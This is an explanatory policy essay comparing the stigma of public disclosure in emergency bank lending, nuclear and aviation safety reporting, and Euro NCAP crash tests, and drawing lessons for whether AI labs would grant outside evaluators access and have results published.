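In February 1932 the US government opened the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) to lend to banks during the Great Depression. The RFC kept borrowers' names secret and used codes in messages to its local agencies. In July Congress demanded monthly reports of new borrowers, but the Senate majority leader assured President Hoover that nobody would release the names without congressional approval. On August 22 South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released a list anyway, and the New York Times printed it. Trimble had released four more lists by late January 1933 (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017, *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*).

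The first list is useful to researchers because Trimble did not pick the names. He published every name he had, and these were the banks whose loans the RFC had approved in the last 11 days of July. Banks with slightly earlier loans were left off, at least at first. *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) compared banks on the lists with banks left off and found that depositors withdrew more from the listed banks. An early draft put the loss at 5% to 7% of the ratio of deposits to assets. A later draft, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), added that the effect faded for the first banks once Trimble had named others, as one would expect if a bank suffers less from being named when many others are named too.

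In *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, Vossmeyer (2016) studied the banks' behavior, using the RFC's index cards to count daily requests from banks in five states.

| Period | New applicants per day | All requests per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first list appeared | 3.45 | 4.71 |
| From the first list until federal deposit insurance | 0.60 | 4.03 |
| After federal deposit insurance | 1.23 | 4.65 |

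New applications fell by more than 80%, while existing borrowers kept asking for more. The RFC rejected about the same share of applications as before, so fear of rejection doesn't explain the fall. In Vossmeyer's statistical model, the disclosures raised the chance of a day with no new applicants by 23 percentage points.

The raw drop in new applications probably overstates how much publicity deterred banks. A bank can be a new applicant only once, and almost 700 in these states had already applied by August, so fewer needy banks were left to apply to the RFC for the first time. But new applications stayed low through the banking panic of early 1933, when many more banks must have needed cash, and that is hard to explain without stigma.

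The lists did less harm than the fall in applications suggests. Every $10,000 of RFC money led to about $5,740 of lending by the recipient bank. Appearing on a list reduced this by $319 and raised the bank's chance of failure by about half a percentage point. Vossmeyer also identified 218 banks that never applied but closely resembled successful applicants. RFC loans would have lowered their chance of failure by an estimated 1.6 percentage points, enough to save three or four of them. Nobody knows how many of the 218 did not apply because of the lists.

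Some banks could also borrow from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, which lends against collateral through its "discount window" and in 1932 kept those loans confidential. Anbil and Vossmeyer studied 325 banks in the Southeast that could use either lender. After the first list of RFC borrowers was published, 67 banks that had borrowed from the RFC switched to the discount window or stopped borrowing. Those that kept using the RFC seem to have been more desperate, since their safe assets fell by 9 percentage points as a share of total assets, while the other borrowers' share held steady. Banks already on a list were 52% more likely to borrow from the RFC afterwards, perhaps because they had less left to hide. Anbil and Vossmeyer later concluded, in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (2019), that the RFC kept the weaker banks while the discount window attracted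 the stronger ones.

This is the reverse of what one would expect in AI testing. The labs most likely to fail have the most reason to drop out, and they can release a faulty model untested, whereas a failing bank can't do without cash. However, just as banks moved to a confidential lender, labs might prefer a government tester that keeps results private to an evaluator that publishes them.

### What banks paid to avoid the discount window

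When credit markets seized up in August 2007, the Federal Reserve did not name the banks that borrowed from its discount window, but banks still feared being identified. By the next business day, the Financial Times had named one borrower, Deutsche Bank. The Federal Reserve also published weekly totals for each of its districts, and outsiders could sometimes use them to guess who had borrowed. The Federal Reserve halved the extra interest it charged at the window and offered longer loans, but few banks borrowed.

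In December the Federal Reserve tried auctions instead. Banks bid interest rates for a fixed pot of money, the highest bids won, and every winner paid the lowest winning rate. The auctions were open to the same banks as the discount window and accepted the same collateral, and the Federal Reserve did not name the borrowers from either. But each fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners, and they waited three days for the money, so winning did not make a bank look desperate. The auctions were popular from the start.

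Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, realised that comparing banks' auction bids with the discount window's rate could show how much banks would pay to avoid the stigma of using the window. Suppose the window charges 3%. A bank that bids 2.9% at auction either wins and pays no more than 2.9%, or loses and borrows at the window for 3% on the day the auction money would have arrived. If it bids 3.4%, it might pay up to 3.4% for a loan it could have had for 3%. A bank that doesn't mind using the window therefore has no reason to bid above the window's rate.

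From December 2007 to September 2008, 185 banks bid in 21 auctions, and 56% of their bids were above the window's rate. These bids were higher by 0.44 percentage points on average, and by 1.43 points just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Mistakes don't explain this, because half of the banks that bid above that rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered. Banks also overpaid by similar amounts in two private lending markets.

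On a 28-day loan of $100 million, 0.44 points comes to about $34,000, which is not much for a large bank. Some banks would probably have paid more, since a bid shows only the minimum a bank would pay to avoid the window. More importantly, banks paid extra even though the Federal Reserve was keeping their names confidential. A promise of secrecy had limited value when outsiders could work out the names. Banks outside New York were more likely to overbid, which fits this explanation, since there were fewer borrowers there and each was easier to identify.

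### Naming borrowers two years later

Under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve publishes the names of discount-window borrowers about two years after they borrow. The delay lets the public check whom the central bank helped, but only once the news can no longer start a run.

Some evidence suggests that disclosing emergency borrowing years later does not harm the borrowers. In March 2011, lawsuits by Bloomberg and Fox News forced the Federal Reserve to reveal which banks had borrowed from its discount window during the financial crisis. Kleymenova (2013), in *Consequences of Mandated Bank Liquidity Disclosures*, compared these banks with similar ones that had not borrowed. Over four days the borrowers' shares gained 1.1% relative to the others, and their new bonds later carried interest rates 1.16 percentage points lower. Investors seem to have found the news reassuring, perhaps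 partly because any bank still trading in 2011 had survived the crisis. Releasing the same names in 2008 might have caused panic.

The borrowers nevertheless later held more cash and fewer risky assets. Kleymenova interprets this as the banks trying to avoid needing the window again. If so, they feared exposure even after investors had rewarded them for it. They may have worried less about shareholders than about other banks, which lend to one another at short notice. Or the crisis that had forced them to borrow may have made them more cautious.

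The delay has not removed the stigma. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) finds that some banks still paid more than the window's rate for overnight loans from other banks between 2014 and 2024. In the year after May 2023, small American banks did so for about half of the money they borrowed this way. During the turmoil of March 2023, banks that overpaid had already lodged enough collateral at the window to borrow, on average, three-quarters of the amount there. They were also more than three times as likely to fail as other banks. Banks that used the window were less likely to fail than a typical bank, so outsiders who took this borrowing as a sign of weakness were mistaken, at least over these years.

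These results can't show whether a two-year delay is better or worse than permanent secrecy, because stigma existed before the Act too. The delay also doesn't stop people from identifying borrowers sooner by other means. The Federal Reserve has published less regional detail since 2020, but Kelly (2024) argues in *Weekly Fed Report Still Drives Discount Window Stigma* that its weekly figures still cause much of the stigma.

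The legal scholar Hal Scott doubts that stigma matters as much as economists think. In *Stigma and the Discount Window* (2026), he argues that a bank might reasonably pay more for an overnight loan from another bank because it needs no collateral, while a discount window loan does. Armantier and his co-authors had anticipated this objection, arguing that banks mostly pledge assets at the window that private lenders wouldn't accept, so pledging them costs little. They also found similar results in other markets.

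Scott's better argument is about what banks do when they are close to failure. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, tried to borrow from the discount window, but practical obstacles and collateral rules hindered it. Within a week, the window's lending to other banks rose from $4.6 billion to $152 billion. Banks close to failure evidently overcame their reluctance to borrow, as the weaker banks had in 1932.

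A bank that waits for a crisis before preparing to borrow can run out of time. Depositors took $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. The bank had pledged little collateral at the Federal Reserve's discount window and hadn't tested its ability to borrow there for more than a year. Signature Bank, which failed the same month, had pledged none and hadn't run a test for over five years. Stigma may have discouraged the banks from preparing, or their managers may just have neglected to. A lab that has never set up secure access for outside evaluators would have the same problem if it suddenly needed their help.

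### Trying to make borrowing ordinary

If borrowing looks bad because only troubled banks do it, one remedy is to get healthy banks to borrow too. In March 2020 the eight largest American banks announced that they had all used the discount window, hoping others would follow. More banks borrowed during the pandemic, but the overpayments of 2023 suggest the effect didn't last.

Armantier and Holt tested compulsory borrowing in a laboratory, where volunteers played banks and investors, and their results suggest that stigma is much easier to prevent than to remove. For 15 rounds the rules encouraged stigma, and for the next 15 the experimenters tried to remove it. When they forced randomly chosen banks to borrow, so that a loan no longer proved a bank was weak, no more than half of the banks were borrowing by the end. In an earlier experiment that had used this rule from the start, more than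 three-quarters did. Even when loans were free and borrowing was always the best choice, fewer than 70% borrowed.

The four labs in METR's pilot on internal AI agents had some of the same protection, because they took part at the same time and none stood out by agreeing. Legal requirements for outside testing would protect labs more, since nobody could infer anything from a lab's participation.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

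Most labs don't need that protection, because being tested is not embarrassing. Google named its outside testers when it launched Gemini 3. A bank is harmed when people learn that it borrowed, whereas a lab is harmed only if the evaluator publishes a bad result. The fall in applications to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation is therefore poor evidence of how many labs would refuse a test for fear of publicity.

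The banks' experience is better evidence about investigations of incidents that nobody outside the lab knows about. If reporters learned that a lab had urgently called in METR, they would assume something had gone wrong, just as depositors did when they saw a bank on Trimble's list. OpenAI did not face this problem in July 2026, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. A lab with a secret incident might avoid outside help unless it could keep the investigation confidential, at least at first.

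The reopening of American banks in 1933 is a closer match for publicity about test results. The government had closed every bank in March and let them reopen as regulators judged them fit, so the public treated an early reopening as a pass. Deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or even stronger banks that reopened days or weeks later, according to *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023). The stigma of reopening late lasted a decade. Labs could reasonably fear a similar stigma if the public reduces an evaluator's report to a pass or a fail.

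But a lab's customers have no reason to hurry to leave before others do. Depositors who wait may lose money because others withdrew first, so even those who trust the bank may withdraw, and a run can destroy a sound bank. A company that uses a lab's model loses nothing by leaving a month after its competitors, and switching takes work. The lab usually has time to explain the finding or fix the fault. Publicity should therefore deter labs from granting access less than it deters banks from emergency borrowing, unless the finding appears just before a launch or while a large customer is deciding whether to sign.

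The difference in speed also affects how long it makes sense to delay publication. Loan records are still useful after two years to anyone checking whether a central bank favoured certain banks. The same delay would have pushed METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol to June 2028, although OpenAI released its next flagship within three months.

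## Confidential safety reporting in nuclear power and aviation

Some of American nuclear operators' safety reports never become public, unlike the names of discount-window borrowers, and NASA publishes pilots' reports only after removing the names. Defenders of these programmes make a similar deterrence claim, arguing that people stop admitting mistakes if outsiders can use the admissions to embarrass or punish them. Both industries have become safer since the programmes began, so the programmes are tempting models for AI labs and evaluators.

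### How nuclear operators inspect one another

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months. Its standards were higher than the legal minimum that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces.

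INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, so its grades matter only because other utilities' chief executives see them. The chief executives of nuclear utilities meet several times a year and have to attend the meeting about INPO's evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants answer to the others, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

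Executives care about one another's plants because an accident at one would hurt them all. The NRC says the industry recognised this when it gave INPO authority to pressure individual members. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, says federal liability law in effect makes the plants insure one another.

Insurers add to the pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities sponsor, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity. It receives INPO's evaluations, though the industry's liability insurers did not at the time of GAO's review. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, INPO is voluntary only in theory, and R in the earlier inequality, the harm from being seen to refuse, is far larger than any harm a bad grade could do.

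AI labs would find it hard to copy the way nuclear utilities share safety problems through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Most American utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so an executive who described a plant's faults to other utilities lost no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing products, and either might rather admit a weakness to a regulator than to the other.

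INPO officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make utilities less cooperative and their staff less candid. They also expected utilities to become defensive and aim only to meet legal requirements, because a published report would criticise a plant for missing a standard the law did not impose. The second argument is more interesting for AI, where evaluators also measure labs against standards stricter than the law. But both were predictions by people who wanted to keep the reports private, and GAO did not test them.

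Secrecy also reduced what the regulator told the public. The NRC published about 90 notices a year warning operators about safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry in confidence. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about a type of relief valve that had been wrongly set at three plants, and dropped it when INPO sent out its own report. Operators still got the warning, and the public could still read each plant's own report of what had happened, but the public could not learn that the NRC thought other plants might have the same fault. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

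The NRC had also cut back one kind of special inspection, from ten in 1981 to about five a year, because INPO was doing similar work. GAO found no evidence that by 1991 the NRC was still relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors could read INPO's evaluations at the plant, but could not copy them or base regulatory action on them. Until August 1990, inspectors mostly decided for themselves whether to read the evaluations. The NRC made reading them compulsory after a House subcommittee complained that nobody had reviewed certain INPO reports on the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire before the plant received its full-power licence.

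### How a court turned the deterrence claim into a rule

In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for a different set of INPO documents, which analyzed significant events at nuclear plants. INPO had given them to the NRC on condition that the agency not pass them on without INPO's consent. The group made its request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. One exemption covers confidential commercial information, and the parties argued for eight years over what "confidential" meant.

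Since 1974, courts had allowed an agency to withhold a company's information if disclosure was likely either to make such information harder for the government to obtain in future or to do substantial harm to the company's competitive position. The first condition is close to the claim that publicity discourages AI labs from granting access. An agency relying on it had to show that the condition was met in the case at hand.

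The NRC found this difficult because, as it admitted, it had ample legal power to demand the reports from plant operators. Its better argument was that operators would write less frankly if compelled. In 1991 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington asked for testimony from working-level employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts.

The full D.C. Circuit then took over the case and decided it without that evidence. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), it ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. Judge James Buckley's opinion kept the old test only for information that companies had to provide. An agency could withhold volunteered information if it was of a kind the company would not customarily make public. Buckley considered it "a matter of common sense" that disclosure would jeopardise the government's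 ability to obtain such information cooperatively.

The court thus adopted a version of the deterrence claim as a legal presumption when it might instead have learned whether the claim was true for INPO. The presumption makes most sense where an agency cannot compel companies to provide information, since a company that feels betrayed can then stop cooperating altogether. The NRC had that power, so at worst it would have had to demand the reports and accept that some would be less candid.

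The campaigners warned that an agency and an industry could now hide information by agreeing that companies would volunteer what the agency could have demanded. They alleged that the NRC had already done this when it dropped plans to greatly expand compulsory reporting after INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. The majority replied that the Act does not oblige agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible.

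Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the appeals court, wrote the dissent. She objected that a company could make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom, and that no judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable. She also argued that the public needed INPO's reports, and the NRC's response to them, to judge whether the NRC was doing its job. She cited a 1990 case in which a court had refused to let the Food and Drug Administration withhold animal tests and complaint surveys on silicone breast implants. The documents reflected badly on the product, so a company would not customarily disclose them.

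Her objection has some force for AI. A lab that had never published a particular kind of bad result could cite that practice to argue that an agency should withhold the next one.

The Supreme Court extended the *Critical Mass* majority's approach in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year. A trial judge ordered disclosure because any harm to the shops would not be substantial. The Supreme Court majority threw out the requirement of substantial harm because it found no such requirement in the Act. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The justices cited *Critical Mass* with approval and saw no good reason to define "confidential" differently when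 disclosure to the government is compulsory. Companies could therefore claim much the same protection for information they were legally required to hand over as INPO had won for information it volunteered.

The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog, and Ginsburg, by then on the Supreme Court, was among the partial dissenters. They wanted agencies to show at least some harm, and lower courts have since moved in that direction. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that a 2016 amendment to the Act still requires agencies to show competitive harm, though the harm need not be substantial, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Law.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026) describes an August 2026 ruling that let officials withhold parts of documents Tyson Foods had submitted about beef labels, because the court found that disclosure would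 foreseeably cause such harm. A lab that objected to disclosure only because it would be embarrassing might have a weaker case.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government's assurance is essential. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider it anyway, and says that information loses its confidential character if the agency announced beforehand that it would publish the information. An agency that tests AI models could therefore tell labs in advance which results it meant to release. Labs that lend their models voluntarily could still decline to take part.

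### NASA as a neutral recipient

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

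The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in May 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage them from trusting the programme. It asked NASA, which has no such powers, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

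According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They can phone the sender to clarify details. They then remove everything that could identify the sender, return the part of the form with the sender's name on it as proof of submission, and destroy the original. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. The most useful reports go into a database that anyone can search. NASA may not reveal a sender's identity to the FAA, which is also barred from asking NASA for it.

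Reporting can also protect pilots from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation by other means, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have no other violation on record from the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and incompetence do not qualify. This protection raises B, the benefit of cooperating, in the inequality, whereas secrecy alone would only reduce the expected loss.

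Reports have grown from about 400 a month at the start to about 11,000 in the first half of 2025:

| Period | Average number of reports a month |
|---|---|
| First days of the programme | About 400 |
| 1993 | 2,525 |
| 2000 | 3,109 |
| 2009 | 4,082 |
| 2014 | 7,508 |
| 2019 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 8,841 |
| January to June 2025 | About 11,000 |

The 2025 figure comes from ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), and the others come from NASA. The fall in 2020 coincided with the collapse in air travel during the pandemic.

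These numbers show that people are willing to use the system, but they are weak evidence of whether flying has become safer. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from how often a problem appears in the reports. Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous incidents in one year and crews report 10% of them, which gives 100 reports. If the next year has 800 incidents and crews report 20%, NASA receives 160 reports, a 60% rise despite a 20% fall in incidents. The actual number of reports has also grown partly because crews can now report online and airlines' own programmes send reports to NASA electronically.

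INPO withholds the whole document, while NASA publishes what happened and withholds only who was involved. NASA's approach works because so many people might have sent a report, about 850,000 according to a NASA overview. An account of an unnamed lab's unreleased model would be much easier to trace, because only a few labs build such models and each has a recognisable way of working.

### When airlines and pilots fell out

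In an Aviation Safety Action Program, staff report mistakes to their airline and the FAA without fear of reprisal. A committee decides whether to accept each report and can recommend corrections. American Airlines began its own programme in 1994 with its pilots' union and the FAA, and other airlines copied it. *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA paper, says such programmes gather details about a particular airline that staff might not report in large numbers to a national system.

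The law protects these reports from public disclosure. FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) implemented a statute that lets the agency withhold safety information submitted voluntarily. The FAA applied it to ASAP reports in 2003 to encourage participation, and FAA's *Order 8000.82A* (2023) later expanded the protection. The FAA has also protected flight-recorder data that airlines collect under voluntary monitoring programmes.

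Levin (2008) reported in USA Today that American, Delta and Comair had all dropped their error-reporting programmes for pilots by December 2008. Union leaders accused airlines of punishing pilots who had volunteered information. American's union wanted stronger job protection for pilots who reported errors, and the programme lapsed in October when the two sides failed to renew it. Pilots at US Airways also left their programme, according to eTurboNews. Any of the three parties to an agreement could end it by refusing to take part.

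The complaints were about employers, and five years of protection from public disclosure had not reassured pilots who feared losing their jobs. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) noted that the programme ended during contract negotiations, so the union may also have used it as leverage. Either way, these programmes failed because of how the people who already had the information might use it. As the dismissals at OpenAI showed, AI evaluators who rely on interviews with a lab's staff face the same difficulty, because a manager who has read a report can punish an employee even if the report is never made public.

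Pilots at these airlines could still report to NASA, which received 50,405 reports in 2008 and 48,986 in 2009. This small decline suggests that the dispute did not make aviation workers as a whole much less willing to report, although the totals would not reveal a sharper change at a few airlines.

American restored its programme on March 27, 2009. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) called it "the last big program" to return. The foundation's president, William Voss, said the protection still had a gap because courts could order the release of the data.

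Two months later, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for making too little use of the reports. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) followed an FAA inspector's complaint that one programme had accepted a report of a fatal accident. According to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, the inspector general wanted the FAA to clarify which incidents to exclude, make clear to employees that the programme was not an amnesty, and create a central database. Without a database, the FAA would struggle to notice that staff at several airlines were reporting the same hazard, the failure that had led to the TWA crash.

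### The pilot survey that NASA withheld

NASA had meanwhile shown how an agency can misuse the argument for confidentiality. Between April 2001 and December 2004 it spent $11.3 million surveying about 24,000 airline pilots and 5,000 private and other non-airline pilots about safety problems, according to AIN's *NASA Set To Release Pilot Safety Survey* (2007). A survey that asks a sample of pilots the same questions can estimate how common a problem is, whereas voluntary reports include only what people choose to mention. The results reportedly suggested that runway incursions and aircraft flying too close together were more common than official records indicated.

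When the Associated Press requested the pilot survey data under the Freedom of Information Act, NASA refused. Thomas Luedtke, a senior official, wrote that publication could undermine public confidence in the airlines and affect their profits, according to AviationPros' *Airline profits not valued more than safety, NASA says* (2007). He did not give pilots' willingness to answer as the reason.

NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, soon disowned that reason. At a congressional hearing on October 31, 2007, he called the wording regrettable and said the main purpose had been to protect confidential commercial information and the anonymity of individual pilots, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA*. Anonymity was a legitimate concern, since a detailed account of a rare incident can reveal who was flying. But NASA could protect pilots by removing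 identifying details, and Griffin ordered staff and the contractor to do so. Agencies and companies can cite sources' anonymity as a reason for secrecy when they are protecting an industry's image. One way to tell is whether they would publish a version without identifying details.

NASA released more than 16,000 pages on New Year's Eve. SpaceNews described them as hard to decipher, and Griffin told reporters that the agency had not fully analysed the data. The pilots' comments included complaints about overloaded radio frequencies and "pilots asleep on flight deck", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA releases partial results of pilot survey*.

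The airline pilots' union had warned that people could draw inaccurate conclusions from raw data. That concern had some basis. Smithsonian magazine's *Pilot Survey Was Flawed, Says Report* says that the National Research Council, which NASA asked to check the survey, later found it flawed. But flaws in a survey are a reason to publish its methods and limitations along with the answers, and NASA's refusal to release the data had kept outside experts from finding the flaws themselves.

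The release also offers a rough test of whether publicity discourages reporting. Pilots would probably have sent fewer reports to NASA's reporting system if the release had made them distrust the agency, but reports rose from 45,603 in 2007 to 50,405 in 2008. The test is weak because the survey was a separate project and NASA had removed names before publishing. Still, it suggests that pilots could tolerate embarrassing headlines about aviation as long as nobody could identify them.

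### Did confidentiality make these industries safer?

Nobody can measure how confidential reporting affects safety by comparing plants or airlines with and without it, because every operator of an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO and anyone in aviation can report to NASA. Other things also changed during the decades these programs have operated. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the improvement of the previous 20 years to INPO, utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and rules that concentrate on the largest risks. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) calls the number of accidents its system has prevented "unknowable".

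There is better evidence that the reports themselves are useful. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, and some led directly to repairs. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that crews could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers showed different directions for the same holding pattern. Reports to NASA also contributed to a 1981 rule on cockpit distractions.

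The FAA's decision to hand the system to NASA and the disputes of 2008 both suggest that many people would not have sent these reports without confidentiality if they expected punishment. That is good evidence for protecting individuals from their employers and regulators, but much weaker evidence for protecting companies from bad press, because a pilot can lose a career over one admission while an airline can usually survive a critical article.

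Confidential reporting systems may have improved safety more by sharing warnings than by keeping reports secret. United kept its 1974 near miss within the company, and the crew of TWA Flight 514 never heard about it. NASA and INPO both addressed this problem by passing warnings from one company to its competitors or peers. If an AI evaluator shared its findings with only one lab, the arrangement would be closer to what United did.

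The argument that confidentiality encourages candour also applies to only part of an AI evaluator's work. NASA depends entirely on people's willingness to describe what happened, and INPO depends heavily on it. An evaluator who tests a model directly will get the same answers whether or not the results are for publication, although a lab that expects publicity may share less with the evaluator. The case for confidentiality is therefore stronger for interviews and internal documents than for test results.

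Both industries also combine confidential reports with public information that companies cannot suppress:

| Confidential or anonymous | Public |
|---|---|
| INPO's plant evaluations and analyses of events | Operators' compulsory reports of events to the NRC, and the NRC's own safety notices |
| The names of people who report to NASA | NASA's database of reports without names |
| Reports to airlines' own programmes | Investigations of accidents by the National Transportation Safety Board |

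Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and determining its probable cause, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). NASA's confidential reporting system covers the near misses and smaller errors that come before accidents. Airlines therefore have a reason to act on confidential warnings, because ignoring them would risk a public investigation after a crash.

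AI has no equivalent public record. No American agency has a duty to investigate every serious incident at a lab, and METR could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it. If labs had the same confidentiality as nuclear power and aviation but no public investigations, outsiders would have little way of knowing whether anyone had acted on a private warning.

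## Crash-test ratings of cars

Crash testers can buy the cars they test, whereas AI evaluators need labs to let them in and NASA's reporting system needs people to volunteer information. Since 1997 the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has crashed popular models and published the results, whether or not the manufacturers liked them. Manufacturers at first attacked the programme, but within about a year some were paying to have their cars tested.

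### One star for the Rover 100

Britain's transport department started Euro NCAP, and the Swedish road authority, an international federation of motoring clubs and a consumer testing group joined in November 1996. Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small hatchbacks, on February 4, 1997. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Renault Clio and Vauxhall Corsa earned two, and the Rover 100, one of Britain's best-selling small cars, earned one.

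In the frontal test, 40% of the car's width hit a crumpling barrier at 64 km/h. Euro NCAP (1997) reported that the crash pushed the Rover's windscreen pillar back 488 mm and its steering wheel 312 mm. The driver's door split apart, and the testers needed tools to open it.

Roger King of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British industry's trade body, complained that "these tests have been designed on purpose so that cars fail them", according to The Independent's *Nice car*. Rover called the tests "too fast" and more severe than the law required. The testers had made them more severe to show which cars did better than the legal minimum. Hobbs and McDonough, in *Development of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP)*, explain that the test speed corresponds to a collision between two similar cars at about 55 km/h. A test at that speed covers just under half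 of serious and fatal casualties in frontal crashes, while one equivalent to 50 km/h would cover few.

Manufacturers could not keep their cars out of the tests, but they fought to stop the programme from getting European funding. In 1996 the EU's industry commissioner, Martin Bangemann, had warned safety organisations that such tests could damage European carmakers' "brand image". The lobbying failed, and by 1998 the European Commission was one of the programme's sponsors.

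### How manufacturers came round

In July 1997 Euro NCAP published results for 13 family cars. Manufacturers had claimed that no car could earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 did, which made it hard for its competitors to keep saying so. The Mercedes C-Class and BMW 3 Series got two stars. A car industry trade body called the tests "trivial and misleading", according to The Independent's *The high road to disaster* (1997).

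Sales of the Rover 100 from January to May 1997 were 32% lower than in the same months of 1996, and the AA, a British motoring organisation, says Rover withdrew the car a few months after the result. The rating probably contributed to the fall in sales, but the car was an updated version of the old Metro, and without sales figures for its rivals nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to its age.

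Hobbs and McDonough, whose laboratory ran the Euro NCAP tests, wrote in 1998 that manufacturers were improving their cars so fast that it had become hard to decide when to buy one for testing. Some manufacturers had made optional safety equipment standard throughout the EU. Many said privately that they now required new models to earn four stars. Manufacturers had at first argued in meetings with the testers that Euro NCAP should not exist, but these meetings had become useful discussions of method.

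The terms of this cooperation resemble those that AI evaluators and labs negotiate, except on publication. Euro NCAP told a manufacturer that its car might be tested, asked for technical data to set up the test, and invited the manufacturer to watch. Afterwards it supplied all the measurements and met the manufacturer to discuss them. A manufacturer that disputed a result might get a repeat test, but the new result replaced the old one even if it was worse. A manufacturer could also pay for a test of a car that Euro NCAP had not chosen, and Euro NCAP would publish the result whoever paid. Some manufacturers asked for tests early enough to use the results at a car's launch. They were now seeking something like a pre-deployment evaluation, though they had no right to stop publication.

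Euro NCAP later raised its standards. It added an optional side-impact test against a pole, and in June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn a new maximum of five stars. By February 2017 Euro NCAP had published more than 600 ratings and crashed more than 1,800 cars, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Recent annual totals, from Euro NCAP (2023) and Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* (2026), vary widely:

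| Year | Cars rated |
|---|---|
| 1997 (first two rounds) | 20 |
| 2022 | 73, including variants of cars already rated |
| 2023 | 17 |
| 2024 | 41 |
| 2025 | 108 |

Tougher rules took effect in 2023 and again in 2026, so manufacturers probably hurried to get ratings in the years just before. Euro NCAP gives the 2026 rules as one reason for the 2025 record. It also mentions new brands, many of them Chinese, that need good ratings to compete in Europe. These companies had no track record with European buyers, and a public test gave them a way to establish one.

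### Why a public test won them over

A manufacturer gained nothing by refusing to cooperate, because the testers could buy its car anonymously from a dealer. In the earlier inequality, a lab avoids the expected loss from publicity by refusing access, but a carmaker that refused to cooperate still faced that loss and gave up its chance to check the test setup and dispute mistakes.

The results were also easy to compare because Euro NCAP tested rival cars of similar size in the same way and published their scores together. A company could therefore benefit from a rival's bad score. A manufacturer with a bad score could redesign the car or do better with its next model, and the same star system would show the improvement.

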